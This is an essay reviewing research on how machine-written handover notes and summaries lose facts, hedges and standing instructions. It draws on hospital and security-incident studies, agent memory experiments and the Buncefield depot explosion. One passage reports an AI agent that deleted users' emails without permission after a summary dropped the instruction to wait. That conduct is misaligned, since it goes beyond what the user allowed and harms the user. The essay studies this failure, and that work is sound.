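If the software keeps only one of two conflicting readings, the reader cannot see that they conflicted. The system in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* compares an event log with a worker's written report, keeps both versions when they disagree, and marks the conflict. However, the current system does not label the source of each statement in the finished report, so the reader gets less of this information than the program has.

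A repeated fault is a pattern across several entries, each of which may deserve little space on its own. Similarly, the agents' notes in Liu's games often left out rules that took several turns to work out, because each writer had seen only one turn and a short summary of the rest.

Shorter notes can also leave out uncertainty. For *Facts Without Rules* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues had language models condense office conversations about topics such as scheduling and customer support into handoffs for other AI agents. The conversations contained restrictions such as "for the coordinator only" and hedges such as "not confirmed". The researchers scored how well these survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact). The average was about 0.80 in free-form summaries with no length limit and about 0.57 when the limit was 25 words. The facts needed for the next task survived almost completely in both.

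Three of the four types of phrase in that study concerned privacy, so its figures give only a rough idea of how often "may be leaking" would become "is leaking" in a plant's summaries. Hedges could easily be dropped there for the same reason, since they look like words that can be cut. But an operator may shut down a healthy unit after reading "heat exchanger leaking", or run a damaged one if the note omits the suspected leak.

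Reasons are even less likely to reach the note, because machine data seldom include them. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examined coding agents that took over interrupted programming jobs. Agents that received only the code, with no note or record of earlier attempts, had less to read at first but later repeated tests and had to work out what their predecessor had intended. Repeating a software test usually takes little effort, but repeating a test in a plant may mean reopening the valve to the cracked pipe.

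### When the note contains nothing about a subject

A note may omit the standby pump for at least three reasons. The pump may have passed its test, leaving nothing to report. Perhaps nobody tested it. Or it may have failed, and the writer or the software left the failure out. These cases call for different actions, but the incoming operator cannot tell from the omission which one applies.

The more reliably such notes report failures, the more reassuring the blank should be. In the pump example, suppose the operator knows that somebody ran the test and that notes mention nine out of ten failed tests. The missing line then lowers the chance of failure from 0.5 percent to about 0.05 percent. If nobody ran the test, the missing line is no evidence about the pump, and the chance stays at 0.5 percent. If the test failed and the note left it out, the chance is 60 percent.

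If the loss from a cooling failure were 200 units, the operator would go ahead whether the chance of failure was 0.05 or 0.5 percent. If the loss were 1,000 units, however, the break-even point would be 0.2 percent, and the operator would go ahead knowing the test had taken place but postpone knowing it had not. If the blank in the note could mean either, the operator can't tell which choice is right.

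Short, explicit entries such as "standby pump started normally at 02:10" or "standby pump not tested" remove some of the ambiguity. The prompt that Schumacher and colleagues adapted for their medical summaries originally had separate headings for present, absent and unknown findings. A plant could use the same headings for its main protections, though it would have to keep the list short enough to read.

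Such headings help only if a program bases "tested, no fault found" on a record of the test, not on a lack of entries. Even then, readers cannot see that a caveat is missing from an otherwise complete line. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent given a fact without its restriction cannot tell that the restriction ever existed.

### Writing for decisions that nobody has foreseen

The harm from an omission is easy to calculate in the pump example because there is only one decision and everyone knows what it is. The writer of a real note doesn't know which decisions the next shift will face. *Structured State Reconciliation* adds that the note may have to be written before anyone knows who the incoming worker will be, and that nobody can ask what that worker already knows. It therefore compares notes with the true state of the task rather than with a guess about what the reader believes.

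This is a serious objection to choosing facts by their effect on decisions, and a mathematical example makes it more precise. Lin and colleagues consider a record of independent yes-or-no facts. The note needs only one answer if the writer knows which fact the reader will ask about, but it has to keep every fact if the reader might ask about any of them and must always get the right answer.

*On Experiments* also sets out a theorem that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if the second could be produced from the first. Two different one-page notes will usually each contain something that nobody could work out from the other, so each is better for some decisions. Which note a plant should prefer therefore depends on how it will be used, and no general quality score can settle it.

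The decisions operators face at a plant are partly predictable, however. Operators start and stop equipment, release it for repair, bypass protections and respond to a fairly well-known set of emergencies. Employers can therefore follow HSE's advice to work out beforehand what information the next shift will need. Wilkinson and Lardner recommend doing this separately for normal running, abnormal conditions, startup, shutdown and maintenance, according to the hazards of each. They found this had not been done properly at Buncefield. Handovers there concentrated on the busiest pipeline and gave less attention to two others. On the night of the accident, people in the control room were mistaken about which pipeline was feeding which tank.

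Researchers have also tried to rank the information that the next operator needs. In *Using Bayesian belief networks to improve distributed situation awareness in shift changeovers*, Rosário, Amaral and colleagues (2022) studied a polymer injection plant that ran three shifts a day with one operator on each. They interviewed operators and built a Bayesian belief network, which links variables by probabilities so that learning one value changes the estimates of others. According to *Structured State Reconciliation*, they used the network to identify the process variables that most affect the incoming operator's awareness and should come first in a spoken update.

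This is direct evidence from industry that some process variables deserve priority. However, people choose the variables by hand, so the method cannot rank an event that nobody thought to include. Its probabilities also depend on what the operators consider critical. If a whole crew has come to regard an overfilled tower as normal, the network may give too little weight to the tower's level.

A fixed checklist is a simpler way to cover foreseeable decisions. Clark, Stanton and Revell (2019) identified nineteen handover tools and techniques across high-risk industries. According to *Structured State Reconciliation*'s description of their comparison, hospital formats tend to convey an interpretation of the patient's condition, while air traffic controllers' lists give separate facts that the reader must know how to interpret.

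To deal with less likely problems, software could start from a list of possible faults and identify the facts that would reveal each one. Schumacher and colleagues do something similar with up to ten possible diagnoses per patient, giving a fact a high weight if it is the only evidence for one of them, even an unlikely one. Their three medical experts broadly agreed with the method's judgements. The method would still miss the importance of the lettuce if Listeria were not among the ten diagnoses.

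Writers also have to decide whether to reduce the average loss or the worst one. Nearly all start tests pass, so a note designed for average nights might leave them out, while one designed for the worst credible night would include them. Lin and colleagues treat this choice as a value judgment that data alone cannot settle. The case for planning around the worst credible night is strong when hazards can kill people, but a note that includes every imaginable danger will be too long to use.

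Details left out of the note can still be kept where the operator can find them. Lin and colleagues show that keeping a route back to the source is worthwhile when it is expected to prevent more loss than maintaining and using it would cause. In the pump example, looking up the latest start test would cut the expected loss from 1 unit to about 0.02. The operator should look it up if doing so causes a loss of less than about 0.98 units, even though the pump seems very likely to work. But the operator will only look up the test if they think of it, so the note should include at least a line that points to it.

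## How often do machine-written notes leave out something important?

Most measurements of omissions come from hospitals, where doctors can check a summary against the patient's record. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, did this for 100 adult visits drawn at random from an emergency department in San Francisco. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 summarized the doctor's note on each visit. The median note was about 800 words long, and the median summary was 235.

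Two trainee emergency doctors compared each summary with its note and recorded an omission whenever the summary left out something from the note that they considered relevant. They found at least one omission in 47 percent of the summaries, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. They also found fabrications in 42 percent and other inaccuracies in 10 percent. A third of the summaries had no errors.

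The summaries most often left out physical examination findings, such as a heart murmur, a cut or drowsiness. One omitted the concern that the patient had overdosed on the painkiller Tylenol.

Most of these omissions would have done little harm. A senior emergency doctor scored every error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the omissions averaged 0.67. Two omissions, in separate summaries, scored 4, which meant potential for permanent harm. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's stroke emergency response, and the other left out a measurement of the patient's eye pressure. If only omissions this serious count as important, the rate is 2 percent instead of 47. Because the sample had only 100 summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent.

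The fabrication rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the hospital had blanked out identifying details in the notes, and the largest group of fabrications, 15 cases, came from the model filling in the blanks. In the worst of them, the model attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied a summarising tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. In August and September 2024, ten doctors in San Diego tried it on recent patient records and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 46 about missing information and 5 about fabricated or wrong information.

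Dividing 46 by 147 gives 31 percent, but this is not an omission rate, because the doctors chose what to comment on and nobody checked every summary against the full record. A doctor who did not know that a fact was in the record had no reason to complain about its absence. Wrong statements are easier to notice because they appear in the summary, so the true gap between omissions and fabrications may be wider than the comments suggest.

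Some of the missing information never reached the model. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and 27 comments concerned this limit. One doctor complained that it had restricted the summary to two notes. In other cases the model received the information but left it out. One summary did not mention that a patient was having tests before a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered did. The tool also used the same instructions for emergency doctors and family doctors, who look for different things in a record.

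### Handover notes compared with human ones

Those two studies tested summaries of visits and charts, which resemble handover notes but serve other readers. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a hospital ward. They used 1,500 of their 1,600 patient records to train the system. Three doctors then rated the machine-written and doctor-written notes for 50 of the remaining patients.

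Raters scored the notes for safety from 1 (life-threatening risk) to 5 (no identified risk), assuming that nobody would correct the machine's notes before use. The machine's notes averaged 4.06 and the doctors' notes 4.50. The gap in completeness was small, with averages of 4.00 for the machine's notes and 4.16 for the doctors'. But in 13 of 150 ratings of the machine's notes, the safety score for missing information was 2, one step short of life-threatening. No doctor's note scored that low for missing information.

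The raters had helped to prepare the model's training notes, so they were not independent. The model was a version of Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and its results are now mainly of historical interest, but one finding about method still matters. The machine's notes scored far higher than the doctors' notes on automatic measures of word overlap with reference notes, even though the raters preferred the doctors' notes on every quality they judged. The researchers had trained the model to imitate notes of the same kind as the reference notes, so its notes scored well for similar wording, which had little to do with whether they included what the next doctor needed.

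Nurses reached the opposite verdict on a different tool. In a review of 117 surgical summaries, three nurses rated the AI summaries alongside the doctors' own. The AI did better on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness, but not on accuracy or being up to date. Hagland reported the review in November 2026 as that year's work, but it appears to be *Pediatric Nurses’ Perceptions of the Quality and Usefulness of Clinical Summaries* (2025), since the number of patients and the results match.

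Thoroughness is the closest of these qualities to coverage, but the ratings are impressions, and the study reports no count of missing facts. The three nurses also agreed only slightly on four of the qualities and fairly well at best on the other five. According to Hagland, the AI version replaced surgeons' abbreviations with plain English, which took longer to read and sometimes made nurses wonder whether the wording matched what the surgeon meant. A summary can therefore seem more thorough to a nurse because more of it is easy to understand, even if it contains no more facts.

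The largest deployment is in Taiwan, where three hospitals added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to their nursing software in October 2024. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, analysed more than 320,000 handover documents from the first three months. The average time to complete one fell from between 3.5 and 4.3 minutes, depending on hospital and shift, to between 1.2 and 2.5 minutes.

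Omissions were not measured directly. The nearest figure is the share of drafts that nurses changed before confirming them, which ranged from 51 to 86 percent across hospitals, shifts and months. (One hospital's counts of changed drafts are identical in October and November on all three shifts, so some of these figures may be wrong.) The percentages do not distinguish between adding a missing symptom, correcting a number and rewording a sentence. Nurses may also have confirmed some drafts unchanged without noticing that something was missing.

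Time windows could also cause gaps in the Taiwanese notes. The software requested vital signs from the past eight hours, laboratory results from the past 48 hours and imaging reports from the past 24 hours. An abnormal scan from two days earlier would be outside the window, and the note would contain the prescribed phrase "No radiology reports available", which a nurse could take to mean that the patient had not had a scan.

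The hospitals store both the draft and the version each nurse confirms. Chen and colleagues plan to compare them, which would show what nurses add. This would give a minimum figure for omissions in everyday use, because it would include only the gaps that nurses noticed.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models can read much more at once. Kahl and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000 tokens, about fifty times the limit of the tool they tested. A hospital using such a model would rarely have to leave out whole notes for lack of room.

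It is less clear that better models are better at choosing what to keep. Williams and colleagues ran the same 100 visits through GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor:

| Summaries containing | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| A fabrication | 64% | 42% |
| An omission | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4 made far fewer false statements but left out something relevant almost as often. Its summaries were about a third shorter, so they had less room for the same facts.

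*OmitEHR*, a more recent paper by Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result. In its tests of omission-finding software, two doctors agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 hospital summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those summaries condensed whole hospital stays, so the result does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse than GPT-4.

None of these studies tested the leading models at the end of 2026, which are much more capable. Those models may well omit less, but these figures don't measure any improvement.

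### Incident summaries

Google has published two comparisons of machine-written and human-written incident summaries, with different results. Both concern security incidents, such as an intruder breaking into a computer or an employee accidentally publishing a password. In the first, Google (2024) showed its security teams 50 summaries by people and 50 by a language model without revealing which was which. It reported that the model's summaries covered all the key points and that the teams rated them 10 percent higher than the human-written ones. Drafting with the model took about half as long.

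Google gave no count of omissions and did not say whether the reviewers had read the underlying incident records. Its software replaced long sections of logs and code with short placeholders before passing the text to the model, to save space and reduce fabrications. The model therefore could not include an important detail that appeared only in those sections. Early versions of the instructions produced summaries that missed the impact of an incident or what staff had done about it. Google got better results by adding two good examples written by people.

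In the second comparison, reviewers did read the record first. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five types. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise the investigators' notes, then showed Google security analysts its summary beside the original human one, again without labels. The analysts preferred the human summary in 61 percent of 211 comparisons.

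When the researchers sorted the analysts' reasons, they found that analysts faulted the AI summary for missing details in 35 percent of comparisons, but praised it for including more than the human one in 41 percent. The clearest difference was in accuracy, where analysts criticised the AI summary in 42 percent of comparisons and the human one in 4 percent. The human summaries were therefore more accurate, but not clearly more complete. One analyst mistook a human summary for a machine-written one and called its errors hallucinations.

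Completeness varied with the type of incident. Analysts found the AI summary incomplete in 62 percent of comparisons about malicious software, but in only 23 percent of those about break-ins to cloud computers. One omission was the investigators' finding that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key. Negative findings like this are easy to cut, but they show how serious an incident was.

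Another draft said a case was closed because no action was necessary, when the investigators had actually closed it for lack of supporting data. In a plant, the same mistake could turn "could not test the pump" into "pump needs no repair".

The most favourable result was for AI drafts that analysts had edited. Two other analysts preferred these to the original human summaries in 77 percent of cases and preferred the originals in 11 percent. However, the originals came from routine work in earlier years, while the edited versions came from people who knew they were in a study. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries the same participants wrote from scratch.

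Researchers have also tested language models on a harder task, working out why a cloud service failed. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from services such as Microsoft Azure and GitHub, removed the cause of each failure, and asked models to infer it from the rest. Annotators examined 375 answers from three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They judged 99 correct, but 90 of those lacked technical detail that the engineers' own explanation contained.

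The model was never given the missing details, so the 91 percent figure is not an omission rate. The result still shows how a vague answer can pass as correct. In one case, users could not attach files because engineers had changed the configuration of a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The model blamed "the backend service, API, or database". That answer was wrong and an engineer could not have acted on it, but it scored well on automatic measures because it repeated words such as "file upload" from the description of the problem.

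The experiment also included a summarising step that may have affected the results. GPT-4.1 condensed each report, and all the models, including GPT-4.1, worked from the condensed version. When asked how to fix a failure, the models often invented steps, which Tran and colleagues attribute partly to summaries with too little information.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the reviewers did | Result for machine-written text | Result for human-written text |
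|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Checked 100 summaries against the doctor's note | 47% omitted something relevant | Not tested |
| Kahl and colleagues | Commented on 147 summaries | 46 comments about missing information | Not tested |
| Hartman and colleagues | Scored notes for 50 patients | 4.00 out of 5 for completeness | 4.16 out of 5 |
| *Pediatric Nurses’ Perceptions of the Quality and Usefulness of Clinical Summaries* | Rated summaries for 117 patients | Higher for thoroughness | Lower for thoroughness |
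| Kramer and colleagues | Read the record and compared summaries 211 times | Criticised as incomplete in 35% of comparisons | Less complete than the AI's in 41% |

These results are in different units, so ranking the tools by them would be a mistake. Even two percentages may not be comparable. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 450 clinical notes with an omission rate of 3.45 percent, but that rate and the 47 percent figure might measure different things, one describing single pieces of information and the other whole summaries.

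Suppose a model drops each relevant fact with probability p, independently of the others, and the record contains n relevant facts. The chance that the summary omits at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 3.45 percent chance of omitting each relevant fact, independently of the others, the chance that it omits at least one is 16 percent for a record with 5 relevant facts, 47 percent for one with 18, and 97 percent for one with 100. The same model could therefore look very good or very bad depending on the length of the record and whether omissions are counted per fact or per summary. Real omissions are not independent, since a model may drop a group of related facts together. In one of the San Francisco summaries, for example, GPT-4 left out all the imaging results.

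The number of relevant facts also depends on who is judging. A reviewer who expects every examination finding in the summary will record more omissions than one who wants only the diagnosis and plan. Williams and colleagues' reviewers initially agreed on 92 percent of their judgements about omissions, a little less than for inaccuracies or fabrications. That figure somewhat overstates their consistency, because most sections of most summaries had no omission and were easy to agree on.

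To find omissions, reviewers also need to know what was in the record. The San Francisco doctors had an 800-word note to check against and could read all of it. Checking a summary of a thousand-page chart the same way would take hours, and a reviewer with less time will find fewer omissions. A low count may therefore mean that the summary was good or that the check was superficial.

An omission rate for machine-written text alone cannot show whether the machine leaves out more than a person would. Williams and colleagues did not ask doctors to summarize the same visits, so doctors might have omitted something relevant just as often. Human-written texts also had gaps in the studies that included them. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt such a tool, the difference between the human and machine rates matters more than the machine's rate alone.

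### From hospitals to control rooms

None of these studies took place in an industrial control room, so they don't give an omission rate for notes at a refinery, power plant or grid operator. The hospital rates can't serve as a rough estimate either, because the San Francisco model worked from one or two pages in which a doctor had already decided what mattered. A plant's records are mostly readings and alarms that nobody has interpreted, and a model would have to find the important facts among far more routine ones.

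However, a plant could use fixed rules instead of a language model to copy some of that material into its notes, such as records of open work orders and bypassed safety devices. Hartman and colleagues did this with laboratory results, vital signs and medications, and used the model only for the narrative sections. Omissions of the plant's rule-copied items would depend on the rules and the underlying records, so a hospital's figure for a language model would not apply to them.

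Harm scores for medical notes apply to industrial plants even less well than omission rates do. The average of 0.67 out of 7 describes errors that each affect one patient, and most patients in that study were well enough to go home. At a plant, a single omission can contribute to many deaths, as at Texas City, so a low average would give little reassurance.

The ways information went missing are more likely to carry over to plant logs. Language models omitted relevant facts from their input in both emergency medicine and computer security, although the records and readers had little in common. It would be surprising if plant logs were an exception. Time windows and input limits also affect any kind of record in the same way, and a plant reviewer who has not read the log is no more able to spot an omission than a nurse who has not read the chart.

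A plant could use similar methods to measure how often its own notes leave out something important. It could take closed cases, as Kramer and colleagues did, and choose them by type to include startups, bypasses and interrupted maintenance, since a random sample would consist mostly of quiet shifts. Operators who know how each case turned out could list the facts the next shift needed, then check both the software's note and the original human note against that list.

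## How can a slowly developing fault disappear from the notes?

A developing fault is a defect that builds up over hours or weeks and may not stand out in any one shift. The fault behind the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, was typical. The level gauge on one tank stuck 14 times in 102 days, and each time somebody got it working again. Each episode looked minor, and checking each note against its own shift's records would have missed the fault.

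### Fourteen stickings at Buncefield

Britain's safety and environmental regulators, acting jointly as the Competent Authority, investigated for over four years. They published the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended.

Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance on 31 August 2005. When its gauge stuck, the control room screen showed a constant level even if the fuel level in the tank was changing. Supervisors often fixed this by "stowing" the gauge, raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. Sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, who never found out why it stuck.

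The gauge stuck 14 times, and supervisors logged only some of these as faults. None appeared in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. The handover form recorded conditions at the end of a shift, not incidents during it, so a gauge that stuck at midnight and worked again by one o'clock would have looked normal when the supervisor filled in the form.

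Suppose a sound gauge sticks at random, once a year on average. The chance that it sticks at least twice in 102 days is about 3 percent, and the chance that it sticks at least four times is about 1 in 5,000. One instance is easy to dismiss, but 14 leave no real doubt that the gauge is defective. If the 14 instances were spread evenly among the site's eight supervisors, each dealt with the problem only about twice.

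The staff had some sense of the problem. One supervisor asked for a backup safety switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable, and supervisors sometimes used an alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full. But according to the Competent Authority, nobody on site knew how unreliable the system was.

On the evening of 10 December, petrol began flowing into Tank 912. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when to act, but all three alarms depended on the gauge's reading, so they could not sound. An independent switch should have stopped the flow at a higher level, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering, and the switch did not work. Petrol was overflowing by 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded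 just after six, injuring more than 40 people.

A full list of every time the gauge stuck would have given managers a strong reason to replace it and to check the switch they were relying on in the meantime, though it would not have revealed the missing padlock. The regulators rank the lack of an effective fault log, and of maintenance that responded to faults, among the most important management failures behind the accident.

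### Judging each shift alone

People kept the records at Buncefield, but software that writes each note from one shift's records could repeat the problem. "Tank 912 gauge stuck at 02:10, freed by stowing, now reading normally" would be a good summary of one night. A reviewer who compared it with that night's records would find nothing missing, because the gauge had stuck before on earlier shifts.

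When a part sticks for the fourteenth time, the log entry looks much the same as the first, but the note should give it far more prominence. Software can't do that without a record of the earlier times. If it ranks events by their consequences within the shift, it will put a brief fault that delayed nothing near the bottom every time.

A program that reads only alarm lists might miss the sticking gauge, because a flat reading below the alarm limits sets off no alarm. Later versions of Buncefield's gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading disagreed with data on how the tank was being filled.

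### Comparing with the last shift

Giving the software the previous shift's readings helps with sudden changes but not slow ones. Suppose a pump bearing is wearing out. Its vibration starts at 2.0 millimetres per second and rises by 0.15 each shift, and the alarm limit is 4.5. The software mentions vibration only if it has changed by more than 0.5 within the shift.

| Shift | Vibration at the end (mm/s) | Change within the shift | Change from the original 2.0 |
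|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 4.40 | 0.15 | 2.40 |
| 17 | 4.55 | 0.15 | 2.55 |

The rule never fires, and the vibration passes the alarm limit in the 17th shift. If the software instead compares each reading with the fixed starting value, the rule fires in the fourth shift with the same threshold of 0.5. With two shifts a day, that gives six and a half days' more warning.

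A moving average only partly solves the problem. If the software compares each reading with the average of the previous five shifts, the gap never exceeds 0.45, because the average rises along with the vibration. Averaging over six shifts gives a gap of 0.525, which is just enough to trigger the rule, but the rule would still miss a bearing that wore out half as fast.

Wording can hide the trend too. A language model that compares each night with the one before could write "vibration slightly up" 17 times and be right every time. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that summaries preserve the main points and a coherent story, while later questions often depend on exact values, units and times. An engineer could work out when the bearing will reach the limit from 17 vibration readings, but not from "slightly up" repeated 17 times.

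A fixed baseline will raise false alarms unless the software compares readings taken under similar conditions, because a pump may vibrate more when it runs faster. A baseline set after the bearing has begun to wear hides the earlier damage. People's sense of what is normal also drifts, as it did at Texas City, where overfilling the tower had become routine.

### Treating a cleared symptom as a repair

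Stowing made the gauge work again without removing whatever made it stick. In a maintenance system, a technician may close the job whether the cause has been removed or the gauge is only working again, and software that treats "closed" as "repaired" will drop the item from the next note. When the gauge sticks again, it gets a new item with a new start date. Managers would see 14 brief faults, all resolved, instead of one fault that had been open since the summer.

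"Freed, cause unknown" would be more accurate than "resolved", but a later summary may weaken that too. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to a reason for stopping work when one AI agent passes it to another. In one version, the researchers put a deadline ahead of the reason to stop. An AI auditor judged that information had been lost in 28 percent of 120 such handoffs, and in none when the next agent received the restriction directly. The researchers chose wording that might weaken the message, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary notes. But plant notes often mix warnings with schedules, and a summary could turn "do not rely on this gauge" into "keep an eye on the gauge during tonight's delivery".

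### Writing each note from the last

Some systems may produce a running note, which the software rewrites each shift from the previous version and the latest events. Each rewrite can drop an open item. If each rewrite keeps the item with probability p, independently of the others, the item survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. Over ten handovers, that probability is 0.35 if p = 0.9 and 0.82 if p = 0.98.

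Even a 98 percent chance of surviving each rewriting is too low for a fault like Buncefield's. Two shifts a day for 102 days make 204 handovers, and an item would have less than a 2 percent chance of surviving them all. For a 90 percent chance, each rewriting would have to keep the item about 99.95 percent of the time. If the gauge stuck again, it would go back in the note, but as a new fault with no history.

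The loss builds up because each version replaces the one before. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on software that searches for information in several steps, contrasts this with adding new entries and leaving the old ones unchanged. The old entries then lose no more detail, but the list keeps growing.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure what information survives repeated summarising. They involve AI agents and artificial tests, not plant notes, and none uses the leading models at the end of 2026, so the survival rates may not apply to plant notes or to those models.

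Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project requirements in a long conversation and had a model summarise it repeatedly, with more work between rounds. On average, 91 percent of the requirements survived the first round, 62 percent the second and 46 percent the third. If each requirement had a constant 90 percent chance of surviving each round, the figures would have been 90, 81 and 73 percent. Losses probably grew faster than this because the model had to condense more each time, with summaries going from a ninth of the original length to a thirty-first.

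The requirements all departed from common practice; one, for example, called for seven retries instead of the usual three. When a requirement was lost, the model went back to the usual value without expressing any doubt. At a plant, the equivalent might be an instruction to run a pump at reduced speed because its seal is worn. If the note omits that instruction, the next crew will run the pump at normal speed.

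In another experiment, rules disappeared quickly at first and then more slowly. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had coding agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, including a ban on using the internet. When an agent's working text grew too long, the agent replaced it with a summary. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the agents had been told to keep constraints in their summaries.

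About 69 percent of the rules therefore survived the first summary. If each later summary had kept the same share, fewer than 3 percent would have survived ten summaries, but 36 percent did. These averages probably combine very different results from different models. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

Open items at a plant probably differ in a similar way. Suppose half are conspicuous and always stay in the notes, while each of the others has a 0.8 probability of being kept at each rewriting. The average probability of being kept at one handover is still 0.9. After ten handovers, 55 percent of all items remain, more than the simple calculation predicts, but only 11 percent of the inconspicuous ones remain. A minor fault that somebody has already fixed several times is likely to be inconspicuous.

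The same study looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. The next summary kept 81 percent of the users' instructions. It lost only 6 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. *Handoff Debt* similarly reports that short notes between coding agents sometimes kept the general story but omitted the exact warning needed for the next change. A plant's summaries might likewise keep "fill Tank 912 tonight" more reliably than "do not trust its gauge".

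Such losses can go unnoticed when results are good. In Salle and colleagues' main comparison, summarising more often had no measurable effect on task scores for the two models that could read the most text. The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but those files did not contain the rules. Similarly, a plant could meet its production targets for weeks after a warning had disappeared from its notes.

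Omitting an instruction from a summary can lead to harm. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails while it had the full conversation. After a summary replaced the conversation, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

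In their wider tests, mostly with small models, a single summary kept an average of 17 percent of such standing instructions. In one set of tests, about 90 percent survived when conversations were short, but fewer survived as the conversations became ten times longer and the summaries stayed about the same length. If plant notes behave similarly, an old warning is most likely to disappear after a busy night. In the tests, copying the instructions to a separate list outside the summary kept more than 90 percent of them.

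Rewriting can also make a note wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 19 abstract puzzles that it could already solve. The model was shown the correct answers, wrote notes on the lessons from the puzzles, and revised the notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 percent of the same puzzles when it used the notes. Notes written from the whole set at once did not cause this drop.

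One cause was that the model dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A model writing handover notes could likewise change "stowing frees the gauge for a while" to "stowing fixes the gauge".

Small changes can add up to a different story. For *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the last round, it was about a small car that had received compensation after hitting a rock. The facts changed slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai.

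### Reading months of records at once

Software could be better than people at catching a fault like Buncefield's because it can read three months of logs, which a supervisor cannot do in a 15-minute handover. If 204 handover notes average 300 words, they come to about 80,000 tokens, which many current models can process at once. The model could group entries such as "gauge stuck", "912 frozen" and "stowed again" even though they share few words.

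Finding the recurrence might not need a language model. A program could report any gauge that sticks three times within 30 days. If Buncefield's 14 stickings had come at even intervals, such a program would have reported Tank 912 about eleven weeks before the explosion, or about eight weeks before if supervisors had logged only every second sticking. A search of the original logs can therefore find the pattern even if it misses half the entries, while a running note loses the item if a single rewrite drops it.

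Several experimental results support this advantage, though only indirectly. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a very small model read a document in stages and was tested on the twelve facts it contained. The model recalled between 33 and 56 percent of the facts when it overwrote its summary at each stage, and about 95 percent when it kept the original text and looked up the relevant part.

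Liu's study of chains of game-playing agents is closer to the problem of finding a pattern. Agents relying on notes lost 19 to 48 percent of what a model gained from its full history. There was no loss in games whose rules the model could learn within two turns or could not learn at all. The loss was greatest in games the model could learn only after collecting evidence for several turns. In those games, letting each writer read the whole record recovered most of the loss.

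A model that has the whole record in view may still fail to connect its parts. Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up a single fact among as many as 7,000 almost perfectly. But when a question required combining two facts from a list of 500, a model that had the full list answered 6 of 19 correctly. Spotting a recurring fault is more like combining facts, and it is harder in one respect because nobody has asked the model about the gauge. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

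False alarms are another difficulty. On a site with 1,000 working gauges, each sticking at random once a year on average, about 32 would stick at least twice in 102 days. Operators who received all 32 reports might soon stop reading them. Reporting a gauge only after it had stuck four times would remove nearly all the false reports, but would delay the warning about a gauge that was failing. The best threshold depends on what else protects the tank, and at Buncefield the supervisors did not know that the independent switch was not working.

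## Can a note mislead when every sentence in it is true?

A note can contain only true statements, mention every kind of event in the log and still mislead its reader. The invented log below covers a night shift at a plant where pump B supplies cooling water. An alarm goes off when the pump's bearing reaches 85 °C.

| Time | Source record |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | Bearing 66 °C, pump at full speed |
| 21:00 | Bearing 68 °C |
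| 22:15 | Low-battery alarms from four door sensors; technician changes batteries, alarms clear |
| 00:00 | Bearing 74 °C |
| 01:10 | Bearing alarm at 85 °C; operator slows pump to 90 percent, alarm clears |
| 03:00 | Bearing 77 °C |
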